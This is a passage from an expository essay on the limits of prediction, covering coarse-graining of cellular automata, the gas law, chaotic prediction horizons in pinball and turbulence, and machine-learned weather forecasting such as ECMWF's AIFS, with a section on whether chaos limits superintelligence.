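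Rule 110 also has a reduction of this kind, but only to rule 0, under which every cell immediately turns white. The reduction works because rule 110 never produces the block 01010. If P gives this block the symbol 1 and every other five-cell block the symbol 0, the coarse row is white from the first coarse step onwards. This predicts that 01010 will not occur, which could be useful to someone who needed that guarantee, but it doesn't predict which patterns will occur. Rule 110 was also the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, which they take to follow from its universality.

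### Whether the predictable quantity is the one wanted

In their second paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld accept that people might dismiss the rule 0 case as trivial, and they offer a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours built by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. When its cells are grouped in blocks of two, it reduces to a four-colour automaton in which every cell keeps its colour for ever. The coarse picture shows three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything more complicated. However, Albert and Culik had left some entries of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in so that the cell stays unchanged, which presumably made frozen structures easier to find.

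An artificial example in their first paper shows the difficulty more clearly. Each cell holds a letter, which changes under rule 110, and a digit, which changes under rule 128. The combined system is universal, but the digits are easy to predict. They are a pocket of reducibility in Wolfram's sense, but predicting them doesn't help someone who needs to know the letters.

Sometimes the predictable variable is one that people want to know. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of two, which reduces the rule to a three-colour automaton whose colours stand for zero, one or two cars. The coarse version still shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The closure condition holds exactly, although Rule 184 was fairly simple to begin with.

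Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that reductions should become common at large scales. The update table for blocks of seven cells has about two million entries of seven bits each, or nearly 15 million bits. But the eight bits of the original rule generate the whole table, so it must contain many regularities, which they conjecture make valid projections likely. With blocks of two cells (N = 2), about a third of the elementary rules reduce to a two-colour rule, compared with only about one in 16 million four-colour rules with random tables.

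To test the conjecture, they generated 10,000 random automata for each combination of block size and number of colours. As the blocks grew, the share of automata with at least one block that never recurs approached 100 percent. Such a block guarantees only the empty reduction to rule 0, so they ran a second experiment on random tables with limited information. They allowed only projections that assigned each of two coarse symbols to half of the possible block contents, which rules out singling out one missing block. The success rate again approached 100 percent as the information in the table fell. This is good evidence that coarse descriptions are common, but it doesn't prove it or make the coarse variable any more likely to be the one a forecaster needs.

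### The cost of finding a projection

There are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to project blocks of N cells onto two symbols so that both symbols are used. That is 254 for N = 3 and 65,534 for N = 4, the largest block size Israeli and Goldenfeld could search exhaustively. For N = 7 it is about 3.4 × 10^38, and checking them all at one per millisecond would take more than 10^27 years.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, completed the search up to N = 7 on a laptop. Their program fixes a target rule and assigns coarse symbols to one block at a time. As soon as the assigned symbols violate the closure condition, it abandons every projection that contains them. If the condition leaves only one possible symbol for another block, the program fills it in immediately. For N = 4, this took about 79 million comparisons, against 16.7 billion for the exhaustive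 method.

Song and Grochow found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six cells. But in 32 of these the coarse rule is rule 0, which turns every cell white, or rule 255, which turns every cell black. In 12 more it is rule 204, which leaves every cell unchanged. The 16 rules that had no known reduction still didn't reduce to any elementary rule. For rule 30, this excludes all such reductions up to N = 7, although larger blocks or more coarse symbols might still work. In *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) used a method that doesn't fix the target rule in advance. They found that the ratio of reducible to irreducible elementary rules rises strongly with block size, as expected from Israeli and Goldenfeld's argument.

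The search still takes a lot of computation. In Song and Grochow's runs, each extra cell in the block multiplied the work by roughly ten. They suggest that the problem may be NEXP-complete, in which case (assuming a widely believed conjecture) no method could avoid brute force entirely. But the order of the search can greatly affect the amount of work. In one search with N = 7, a lucky choice of the first block reduced the number of comparisons to 60, compared with 241,000 and 1,353,000 for two of their standard orderings. A better guess about where to look can therefore save more work than a much faster computer would. The forecaster also needs to search only once, because a valid projection works for every starting row and every later step.

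### Gas pressure

People often find coarse variables by measurement, without searching through the details. In 1662, Robert Boyle published the law that a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks, long before anyone could derive it from the motion of molecules.

Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, use the air in an office as their example. It contains about 10^25 molecules, and the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the air follows the ideal gas law closely:

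pV = nRT,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. In a sealed steel bottle V and n don't change, so p is proportional to T. If the bottle warms from 20 to 50 degrees Celsius, T goes from 293 to 323 kelvin and the pressure rises by about 10 percent.

The law works partly because pressure is the sum of a vast number of impacts on the wall. The relative random variation in a sum of nearly independent contributions shrinks as one over the square root of their number. For 10^25 molecules, it is less than one part in a trillion. The law also works because the molecules collide so often that any unusual pattern in their speeds disappears long before the bottle's temperature changes noticeably.

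Such a gap between fast details and slow coarse variables is called scale separation. *Quantitative coarse-graining of Markov chains* (2022) studies it in Markov chains, random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. The paper compares two laws for the coarse variables. The exact law averages over the details as they are at each moment, so it keeps changing. The simpler law averages over the details as they would be once they had settled, so a modeller can compute it once in advance. The simpler law is only an approximation, but it should be a good one because the details settle much faster than the coarse variables change.

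*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) draws the much stronger conclusion from the gas law that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. People did find such variables for gases, but it doesn't follow that every system has them. Nobody has found any for rule 30, despite searching. Even in a gas, knowing the pressure doesn't help predict where one molecule will be.

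For a system with randomness in it, the exact closure condition is too strict. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use a version based on probabilities. If X is the detailed process and Z the coarse one, Z is informationally closed when

p(future of Z | past of X) = p(future of Z | past of Z).

Knowing the detailed past then "offers no advantage" for predicting the coarse future, according to *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025). Rosas and colleagues give the example of a computer program that adds a and b. The answer depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing. The review *Emergence* (2025) adds equilibrium thermodynamics and fluid dynamics as examples. It also reports a result by Rosas and colleagues that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, which means that someone can control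 the system at the coarse level without knowing the details. For example, warming the bottle raises the pressure inside it regardless of which molecules the heat reaches first.

A description that is sufficient today may not be sufficient later. If the bottle starts to crack, the shape of the crack matters, but the gas law doesn't include it. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, asks whether a forecaster can know in advance which variables will matter. He starts from the quantity to be predicted and the number of steps ahead, then groups detailed states into classes that lead to the same sequence of values for that quantity. These classes give the coarsest description sufficient for the task. This is more a definition than a method, because finding the classes may require working out where the detailed states lead.

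Palessandro then constructs an infinite system that runs a universal computation, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every candidate variable, whether it will ever become relevant. This makes precise Wolfram's warning that people will eventually have to go below their level of abstraction. But the proof depends on unlimited time and infinitely many states. Even in Palessandro's system, an algorithm can compute the required variables for any given date. In a finite deterministic system, an exhaustive search could determine whether a variable will ever become relevant, although the search might take too long to be practical.

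### When small scales keep affecting large ones

Scale separation exists between molecules and wind, but not within the wind. A molecule of air at sea level travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, while the smallest eddies in the atmosphere are around a millimetre across. Nothing important happens at the sizes in between, so the equations of fluid flow can leave out the molecules. Eddies, however, come in every size from millimetres to many kilometres. Whatever block size a modeller chooses, the largest eddies left out are nearly as large and slow as the smallest ones included.

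A small calculation shows how the closure condition then fails. Suppose P keeps only the average speed of a block of air. The average is 10 metres per second if both halves of the block move at 10, and also if one half is still and the other moves at 20. But the momentum that moving air carries depends on the square of its speed, and the average square is 100 in the first case and 200 in the second. The two blocks therefore have the same coarse symbol but affect their neighbours differently. Adding the average square to the description doesn't solve the problem, because its rate of change depends on the average cube, and so on without end. The modeller has to stop somewhere and estimate the missing term.

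The estimate can still be useful. Sornette and Osorio point out that interactions between scales don't always reduce predictability. In a fluid, small disturbances can grow and merge into large, persistent vortices, which can make the large-scale motion easier to predict than in a simpler chaotic system.

They also describe a model in which the large scale is much harder to predict. As on a pile of sand, a point becomes active when the local slope is too steep, and its activity lets material flow and flattens the slope. If the flattening is fast compared with the growth of activity, and outside disturbances are weak, small fluctuations cascade into avalanches. Many are small and a few are enormous, with no typical size. The points lack the independence that makes gas pressure so steady, because one slipping point can set off its neighbours. Averaging over a larger block doesn't remove the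 problem, since a single avalanche can cross the whole block.

Sornette and Osorio argue that some extreme events may be predictable because of the mechanisms behind them. In their model, when activity grows faster than the slopes flatten, a separate group of very large avalanches appears alongside the smaller ones. They call such events "dragon-kings". Another view, which they reject as a general account of extreme events, is that a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop growing, and nobody can tell at the start which kind it will be. To predict the size of an avalanche that lacks a dragon-king mechanism, a forecaster would have to know the small-scale details that decide whether it stops.

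## Working out how far ahead a forecast can reach

Even an exact coarse rule needs a measured starting value. In a chaotic system, the error in that measurement limits how far ahead the forecast can reach, even with unlimited computing power. This limit is separate from irreducibility, which restricts what a forecaster can compute even from exact data.

### The horizon formula

Suppose the error at the start is δ₀ and grows in proportion to its own size at a rate λ. After a time t it is

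δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerated size Δ, then setting δ(T) = Δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is set to the error from always forecasting the long-run average, T is the prediction horizon. A user who needs more accuracy would set a smaller Δ, which gives a shorter T.

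The initial error appears only inside the logarithm, so each halving of it lengthens T by (ln 2)/λ, the time an error takes to double. Extending the forecast by twenty doubling times therefore requires a measurement about a million times more precise.

The formula holds only if the forecaster's equations are right, because a wrong equation adds new error at every step. δ₀ and Δ must also both be small compared with the system's own variations, which seriously limits the formula's use for weather.

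### Pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. They wrote it for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. As part of the same investigation, Heninger analysed an idealised game of pinball in which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks. The disks have a radius of R = 2 cm and stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them.

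Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance d. The ball then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces in a direction that differs by at least d/R (in radians). Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves at an angle that is wrong by at least 2d/R. Once it has crossed the gap, it is off by at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d.

The error grows at least fivefold per bounce, so λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by at most ln 1000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 bounces. With a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre, we can predict its path for about three bounces before the error reaches 2 cm, and with an instrument a thousand times more precise, for seven or eight.

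Another thousandfold improvement brings the error down to 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Over twelve bounces, that error grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger argues that nobody could do much better, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Irreducibility does not cause this limit, since each bounce takes only school geometry and a phone could calculate a million of them.

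More precise measurement extends the reach of a forecast only logarithmically, but it reduces the error at a fixed lead time in proportion to the starting error. After eight bounces, a starting error of 10⁻⁷ metres has grown to about 4 cm, which makes the forecast useless, while one of 10⁻¹⁰ metres has grown to only 0.04 mm. The better instrument therefore gives a useful forecast of the eighth bounce, though it doesn't help with the thirtieth. The limit also applies only while nobody touches the ball, and good players keep catching it with the flippers.

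### Why the horizon can stay finite

Under the formula, a forecast can reach any distance ahead if the initial measurements are accurate enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids are less predictable than this. Two states that differ by a small observational error would become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this the real butterfly effect and points out that it is much worse than ordinary chaos.

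It arises because a fluid has no single λ. Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of large low-pressure systems double roughly every three days. Errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies beneath the clouds faster still. Palmer gives an example in which a weather model forecasts well for seven days, and its owners buy a computer that can halve the size of the grid boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the finer grid adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three quarter days. Even infinitely many halvings give only

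7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The factor of one half is only illustrative, but the standard theory of turbulence supplies a real one. In that theory, large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass on energy at a constant rate ε per kilogram of air. An eddy of size ℓ and speed u has energy of about u² per kilogram and turns over in a time ℓ/u, so it passes on about u³/ℓ. Setting this equal to ε gives u = (εℓ)^(1/3), and the turnover time is

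τ(ℓ) = ℓ/u = ℓ^(2/3) / ε^(1/3).

An eddy half as large therefore turns over in 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, of the time. Now assume that an error confined to eddies of one size needs about one turnover time to spoil the eddies twice as large. If τ₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts in infinitely small ones reaches them after

τ₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ₀.

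The figure 2.7 depends on that assumption, so the argument establishes only that the horizon is some moderate multiple of τ₀. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* notes that the largest eddies contribute most of the sum. Measuring every eddy down to a thousandth the size of the largest already gives more than 99 percent of the horizon.

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, express the same result as a formula that replaces the logarithmic one for errors of realistic size:

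T ≈ τ₀ (Δ² − δ₀²) / U²,

where U is the typical speed of the largest eddies. Suppose a user tolerates an error of 5 metres per second in the wind and the initial error is 0.5. Then δ₀² is 1 percent of Δ², and removing the initial error altogether would lengthen the forecast by about 1 percent. Valadão and colleagues checked the growth rates behind the formula in a shell model, a simplified set of equations with one variable for each size of eddy. They also cite simulations of three-dimensional turbulence that agree.

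Whether the series converges depends on how the fluid's energy is distributed across eddy sizes. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a lecture from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the time an error needs at each scale as proportional to k^((p−3)/2), where k is the number of waves that fit into a given length and the energy falls off as k^(−p). For the turbulence described above, p is 5/3 and k is proportional to 1/ℓ, so the time is again proportional to ℓ^(2/3). The horizon is finite when p is less than 3. At p = 3, every scale takes equally long, so each further halving of the grid spacing would add the same number of days.

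The main objection to Lorenz's model involves this condition. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, critics object that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results with p = 5/3. In theory, p is about 3 for two-dimensional flow at large scales, and at that value the finite horizon would disappear.

### Viscosity, heat and butterflies

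In real air the series stops, because viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size the logarithmic formula applies again, so better measurement could in principle extend the horizon without limit. Valadão and colleagues show why this doesn't help in practice. In a wind of 10 metres per second blowing over a kilometre, the smallest eddies amplify errors exponentially, at a rate of about 30,000 per turnover of the largest eddies. To extend the forecast by one such turnover, a forecaster would have to reduce the initial error by a factor of e^30,000, a number with about 13,000 digits.

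Long before that, the random motion of the molecules would limit her forecast. Valadão and colleagues ran pairs of simulations from identical starts, with different thermal noise in each run. The runs still diverged, and once the difference had reached the size of the ordinary eddies, it grew just as it does without noise.

Errors in tiny eddies grow fast but stop growing once those eddies are completely wrong, and errors in larger eddies grow more slowly. Putting the fastest growth rate into the logarithmic formula therefore underestimates the horizon, implying that nobody can forecast the wind even a second ahead. The review *Predictability* describes large-scale turbulence as having both a large Lyapunov exponent and a long horizon. Proving that part of a system is chaotic thus does little to show how far ahead one can forecast the rest.

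Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow have Lorenz's property. Palmer connects the question to one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, which asks whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) find evidence for the property in idealised atmospheric models and operational forecasts, as long as the initial errors are on scales much larger than the one at which viscosity acts. They add that the effect is intermittent, so the atmosphere is sometimes more predictable than the argument implies.

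Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), replying to Palmer in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas because molecular friction destroys such a small disturbance. Valadão and colleagues found that in their shell model, a disturbance of that kind first shrinks by several orders of magnitude and then grows exponentially. They conclude that a literal butterfly effect is possible in theory, although the disturbance may become too weak to distinguish from thermal noise.

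Disturbances as small as a butterfly's wingbeat matter much less than ordinary errors in the large-scale wind. Large weather systems contain far more energy than small eddies, so a tiny relative error in them harms a forecast as much as knowing nothing about the eddies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined detailed forecasts of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that large-scale errors often limit such forecasts. If so, better observation of the large scales would still improve them.

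### Estimates for the weather

In theory, atmospheric forecasts must eventually fail, but Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory doesn't show how quickly. Researchers have mostly estimated this by running a weather model from two or more similar starting points and measuring how fast the results separate, as Lorenz (1982) describes. This method treats the model as if it were the atmosphere, so the model's faults affect the estimate.

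*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Lorenz. In the report's early model, errors doubled every five days, so they grew about sevenfold in two weeks. Later models gave somewhat longer horizons. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other experiments, with models detailed enough to represent thunderstorms, errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. Ensemble forecasts, which average out some of the random error, had skill up to about 23 days.

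These are averages, and the horizon varies from day to day. Palmer illustrates this with three equations that Lorenz published in 1963, whose solutions circle one of two centres and occasionally switch to the other. Depending on where it starts, a small ring of possible states either stays together or soon spreads over both centres, leaving the forecaster unable to tell which one the system will be circling. Weather centres look for such differences by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starts. If the forecasts stay close together, the forecaster can trust them further ahead.

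### Vonich and Hakim's 30-day forecasts

Vonich and Hakim asked whether some starting state would let a model forecast well beyond two weeks. They used a small version of GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead from its present state and its state six hours earlier. The model's grid spacing is one degree, about 110 km at the equator, so the results concern large weather systems, not single storms.

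1. Start from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model, and run GraphCast for two days.
2. Measure how far the forecast departs from what ERA5 shows for those days.
3. Calculate how a small change in each starting number would affect that error, and adjust all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. After 100 rounds, lengthen the forecast by three days and continue. The longest forecasts get fewer rounds.

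They did this for 732 starts, two for each day of 2020, and fitted the first 14 days. At ten days, the mean squared error was 86 percent lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted ERA5 states, so the typical error was about 63 percent lower. The mean squared error fell for every start, by between 77 and 91 percent.

For 61 of the starts, Vonich and Hakim extended the fit to 32 days. They judged these forecasts by the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast's departures from the seasonal norm with the real ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. Forecasters usually consider a value of at least 0.6 useful. For the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five and a half kilometres up, the correlation stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5. It remained statistically distinguishable from the unadjusted forecasts' correlation until day 33.

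Vonich and Hakim claim that such starting states exist, but they found them by using the weather that followed, which no forecaster has on the day. They say they do not yet have a way to find them in real time. Adding the average of all the adjustments to the ERA5 states instead reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent, because most of the improvement came from corrections specific to the day.

Finding those corrections by measurement would be very hard. They were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions, but they had to be far more precise. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding errors meant that fitting more than 14 days wasn't worthwhile, so the longer fits used 64-bit numbers. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of slightly different starting states, the difference between the two forecasts doubled about once a day after the third day. At that rate, extending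 a forecast by two weeks would require a starting state about 16,000 times more accurate.

Some of the improvement also arises because a start fitted to the outcome can offset errors that GraphCast makes later in the forecast. To find out how much, Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 adjusted starts to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. Its error fell by at most 21 percent, at day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62 percent. Some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison probably understates how much of the improvement came from more accurate starts, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times and has no input for vertical wind. Still, the larger sample doesn't support the two researchers' earlier study of a single heatwave, which found similar gains in both models.

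Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors spoiled the large scales within two weeks, no starting state should have given good forecasts for four. They take their result as evidence that small scales affect large ones only weakly. But GraphCast lacks the rapid small-scale error growth seen in detailed physical models, so experiments with it cannot test that growth directly. Slightly different starts also lead to very different outcomes in a chaotic model, so a search guided by the weather that actually followed has many outcomes to choose from. The fitted start may have reproduced the large-scale effects of small disturbances that nobody could have observed on the first day. Vonich and Hakim reply that a start would have to be very special to match so many successive states. They also note that the average adjustment makes physical sense, since it strengthens a tropical circulation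 that other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

The experiment is good evidence against treating two weeks as a proven limit on forecasts of large weather systems. It doesn't extend how far ahead forecasters can predict in practice, or show that a feasible network of instruments could do so.

### From chaos to a ceiling on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly everything. They let it have any amount of computing power and memory, but it must obey the laws of physics. They argue that chaos amplifies small uncertainties, and that heat and quantum effects guarantee some uncertainty at the start. Past a certain time, no intelligence can predict in detail what a chaotic system will do. Intelligence is much less useful where it cannot improve the predictions that plans depend on, so greater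 intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

The argument for a limit on prediction is sound for systems as well understood as the pinball table. Heninger and Johnson admit that such limits are harder to prove for messier systems, and they leave open how far chaos in the brain makes behaviour unpredictable. The last step, from prediction to usefulness, is weaker because it holds only for goals that depend on chaotic details beyond the forecast horizon, and many goals don't. An airline, for example, needs to know tomorrow's wind, and for a fixed lead time, a more precise measurement makes the forecast proportionally more precise.

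Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument in 2016 in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes his reply. Lawrence says that anyone who has tried to predict time series knows how quickly uncertainty accumulates, until "further computational power doesn't help". He also includes a source of error that the pinball case leaves out. A forecaster has to simplify the world to make it computable, and the simplification is slightly wrong. He claims that reducing this error takes exponentially more computation, and concludes that there is a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions.

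That claim holds for only some systems. The gas law and the coarse version of the traffic rule discard nearly all the detail, yet their predictions don't get steadily worse. Lawrence is closer to the truth about the weather, because each finer grid takes much more computation and extends the forecast by less than the one before.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that the limits are real but argues that people may be far from them. How far depends on the system. Someone who can judge the ball's position to a millimetre can foresee about two bounces, and the limit is about twelve. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days, while the estimates above for the limit range from 15 days to perhaps a month. So in the two best-studied cases, a perfect forecaster could see between one and a half and six times as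 far ahead as people do. That could matter a great deal against a rival, but it is far from Laplace's intelligence. Nobody has a comparable estimate for an economy or a war.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists things that could hold back even a very powerful AI, including a lack of data, the slow pace of the outside world, and chaos. He thinks some things are so inherently unpredictable or chaotic that even the most powerful AI could not predict them much better than people and computers do today. The horizon formula supports him on how far ahead such things can be predicted. He recommends asking how much greater intelligence would help with each task and how soon, which is a better question than whether the world is predictable.

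A commenter on the essay doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks are unavoidable, given how much intellectual work AI could put into finding a way around them. More thinking won't get around thermal noise, but a planner can often reach the same goal by a route that doesn't require the impossible forecast, and intelligence helps in finding one. On its wiki, AI Impacts similarly concedes that people aided by narrow AI are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence, because chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence without eliminating it.

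### What remains predictable beyond the horizon

A forecaster who can no longer predict a chaotic system's state at a given moment can often still predict what share of the time it will spend in each range of states. For example, the rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part uses up one binary digit per step, so someone who knows the starting number to only 20 binary digits can't predict its value at step 1,000. But over a long run, the value will almost certainly be below one quarter on about a quarter of the steps, because that happens whenever the next two digits are both 0. The exceptions are special starting numbers such as one third, from which the value alternates for ever between one third and two thirds.

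Climate works similarly. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Oslo on a particular day next January, but everyone knows it will probably be cold, so the city can buy road salt in summer. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how often the water will reach a given height over the next fifty years, but doesn't need the dates. Heninger and Johnson add that when a system's statistics are predictable, a modeller can sometimes build a coarse-grained model that the small-scale chaos doesn't disturb. The modeller can also generate typical examples of the system's behaviour and test a plan against them.

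For such statistics, a small error at the start may not matter. Imperial College London's *Computation and the real world* explains that long-term averages can be insensitive to the initial state, a property mathematicians study in ergodic theory. If the weather has this property, a butterfly could change next month's storms but would be unlikely to change how many there are in a century. It remains unclear whether the weather has it.

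Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics are unpredictable. In one, called non-stationary chaos, the statistics change in ways nobody can foresee. For example, a river may cut a new channel during a flood, after which the old record of water levels no longer applies. Forecasters can handle a predictable change, such as the one from summer to winter, by using different averages for each season.

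In multistable chaos, a system's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts. For example, a marble might fall into one of two bowls and rattle around in it forever. Once it is inside a bowl, its average position is easy to predict. But if it starts on the rim between them, a tiny error in measuring its starting position can lead to a forecast of the wrong average, and waiting longer doesn't correct the mistake.

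Some patterns remain predictable even then. Heninger and Johnson give the example of fluid energy spectra, which describe how a flow's energy divides among eddies of different sizes. Someone building a radio mast can use such a spectrum to estimate how much of the shaking will come from slow gusts and how much from fast ones, without knowing when any gust will arrive.

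## Training a fast model and testing it: the case of weather

Weather services have traditionally calculated forecasts within the prediction horizon by solving the equations of air flow on a supercomputer. Learned surrogates can now produce a forecast in under a minute on one graphics processor, and on many measures their forecasts are better. Researchers have tested these models extensively, so weather is a good case for judging what a learned surrogate can do in a chaotic system.

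### How a network learns to forecast

Training a network requires a long, unbroken record of past weather. Observations have many gaps, so most networks are trained on ERA5, the reconstruction that Vonich and Hakim used, in which a physical model fills the gaps. Meteorologists call this kind of reconstruction a reanalysis. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a typical network on the 40 years from 1979 to 2018, with one snapshot every six hours, or about 58,000 in total. Each snapshot contains five quantities at 17 levels of the atmosphere and nine more at the surface, on a one-degree grid, or about six million numbers.

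Training and forecasting then go as follows.

1. Give the network the state of the atmosphere x(t) and let it predict x(t + Δt). The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours.
2. Compare the prediction with the reanalysis for that time, and adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average error.
3. Repeat this for all the snapshots, many times over, and keep the version that does best on a year left out of the training.
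4. To forecast further ahead, feed each prediction back in as the next input. Ten steps of 24 hours give a ten-day forecast.

The measure of error in step 2 affects what kind of forecast the network produces. Suppose a town's high tomorrow will be either 36 or 42 degrees, with equal probability, depending on when a cool front arrives. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 39 degrees, even though the high will not be 39. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that minimizing squared error therefore makes forecasts smooth. A sharp front forecast in slightly the wrong place adds to the error twice, once where the front should be and once where the forecast put it.

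An ensemble can show both outcomes. Networks that produce ensembles usually take random numbers as an extra input, so each run gives a different possible future. Many of them learn by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two members picked at random from the ensemble, and E is the average over such picks. A lower score is better. The first term raises the score when members are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it when they are far from each other. If every member forecasts 39 degrees, the score is 3 whether the town reaches 36 or 42. If half the members forecast 36 and half 42, the score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 in either case.

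The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) points out that a network trained this way has to run only once per forecast step. Diffusion models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, turn random noise into a weather map through repeated small corrections, so they have to run many times per forecast step.

### The forecasts that ECMWF now issues

ECMWF, which works for 35 nations, has gone furthest in publishing what it runs and how. On 25 February 2025, it put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) (ECMWF, 2025). The first version gives a single forecast and was trained to minimise squared error (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). An ensemble version trained on the CRPS followed on 1 July 2025. The ensemble version's successor has run since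 12 May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts of the next 15 days four times a day (ECMWF, *aifs ens 2.0*). *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, lists ocean waves and more land-surface quantities among the additions. With the same upgrade, ECMWF stopped its real-time runs of AI models developed elsewhere.

ECMWF reports that the ensemble version runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. One forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. These figures exclude the time and energy used to train the network and produce 40 years of reanalysis.

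ECMWF (2025) claims gains over physics-based models of up to 20 percent in the best cases. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* bases its comparison on weather balloons and surface stations as well as on ECMWF's own maps of the weather. In an outside check, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two operational models from Google DeepMind with the IFS ensemble, using temperatures near the ground over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the CRPS was 25 percent lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the IFS ensemble, and 17 percent lower for WeatherGen, the operational form of GenCast. But a simple statistical correction of the IFS ensemble's average and spread lowered its CRPS by 14 percent, so much of the advantage over the raw physical forecast was available without a neural network.

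The physical model still gives more detail. The AI ensemble had a resolution of 31 km when it went into operation, against 9 km for the physical ensemble, according to the Belgian meteorological institute's site, meteo.be. The institute calls the physical ensemble indispensable for high-resolution fields. Wessel and colleagues describe other centres as only beginning to blend AI models into the forecasts they issue.

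### Running the weather backwards

Neural networks can forecast the weather well after training on 40 years of records. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could do this from past data alone. They were thinking of a method that finds a past day closely resembling today and uses what followed it as the forecast. One estimate held that this method would need 10^30 years of records. Networks need far fewer, partly because they don't need a near-copy of today's weather. They fit a smooth rule to all the snapshots in the records, and what they learn from a storm in one region can help them forecast a similar storm in another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that another reason is what the training data leave out.

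Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the past. These "backcasting" networks had the same design and data as the forecasting ones, but with the later snapshot as the input and the earlier one as the target. The team judged both by the anomaly correlation for the height of the 500-hectopascal level, the same measure Vonich and Hakim used. Forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days and backcasts for 6.5 days.

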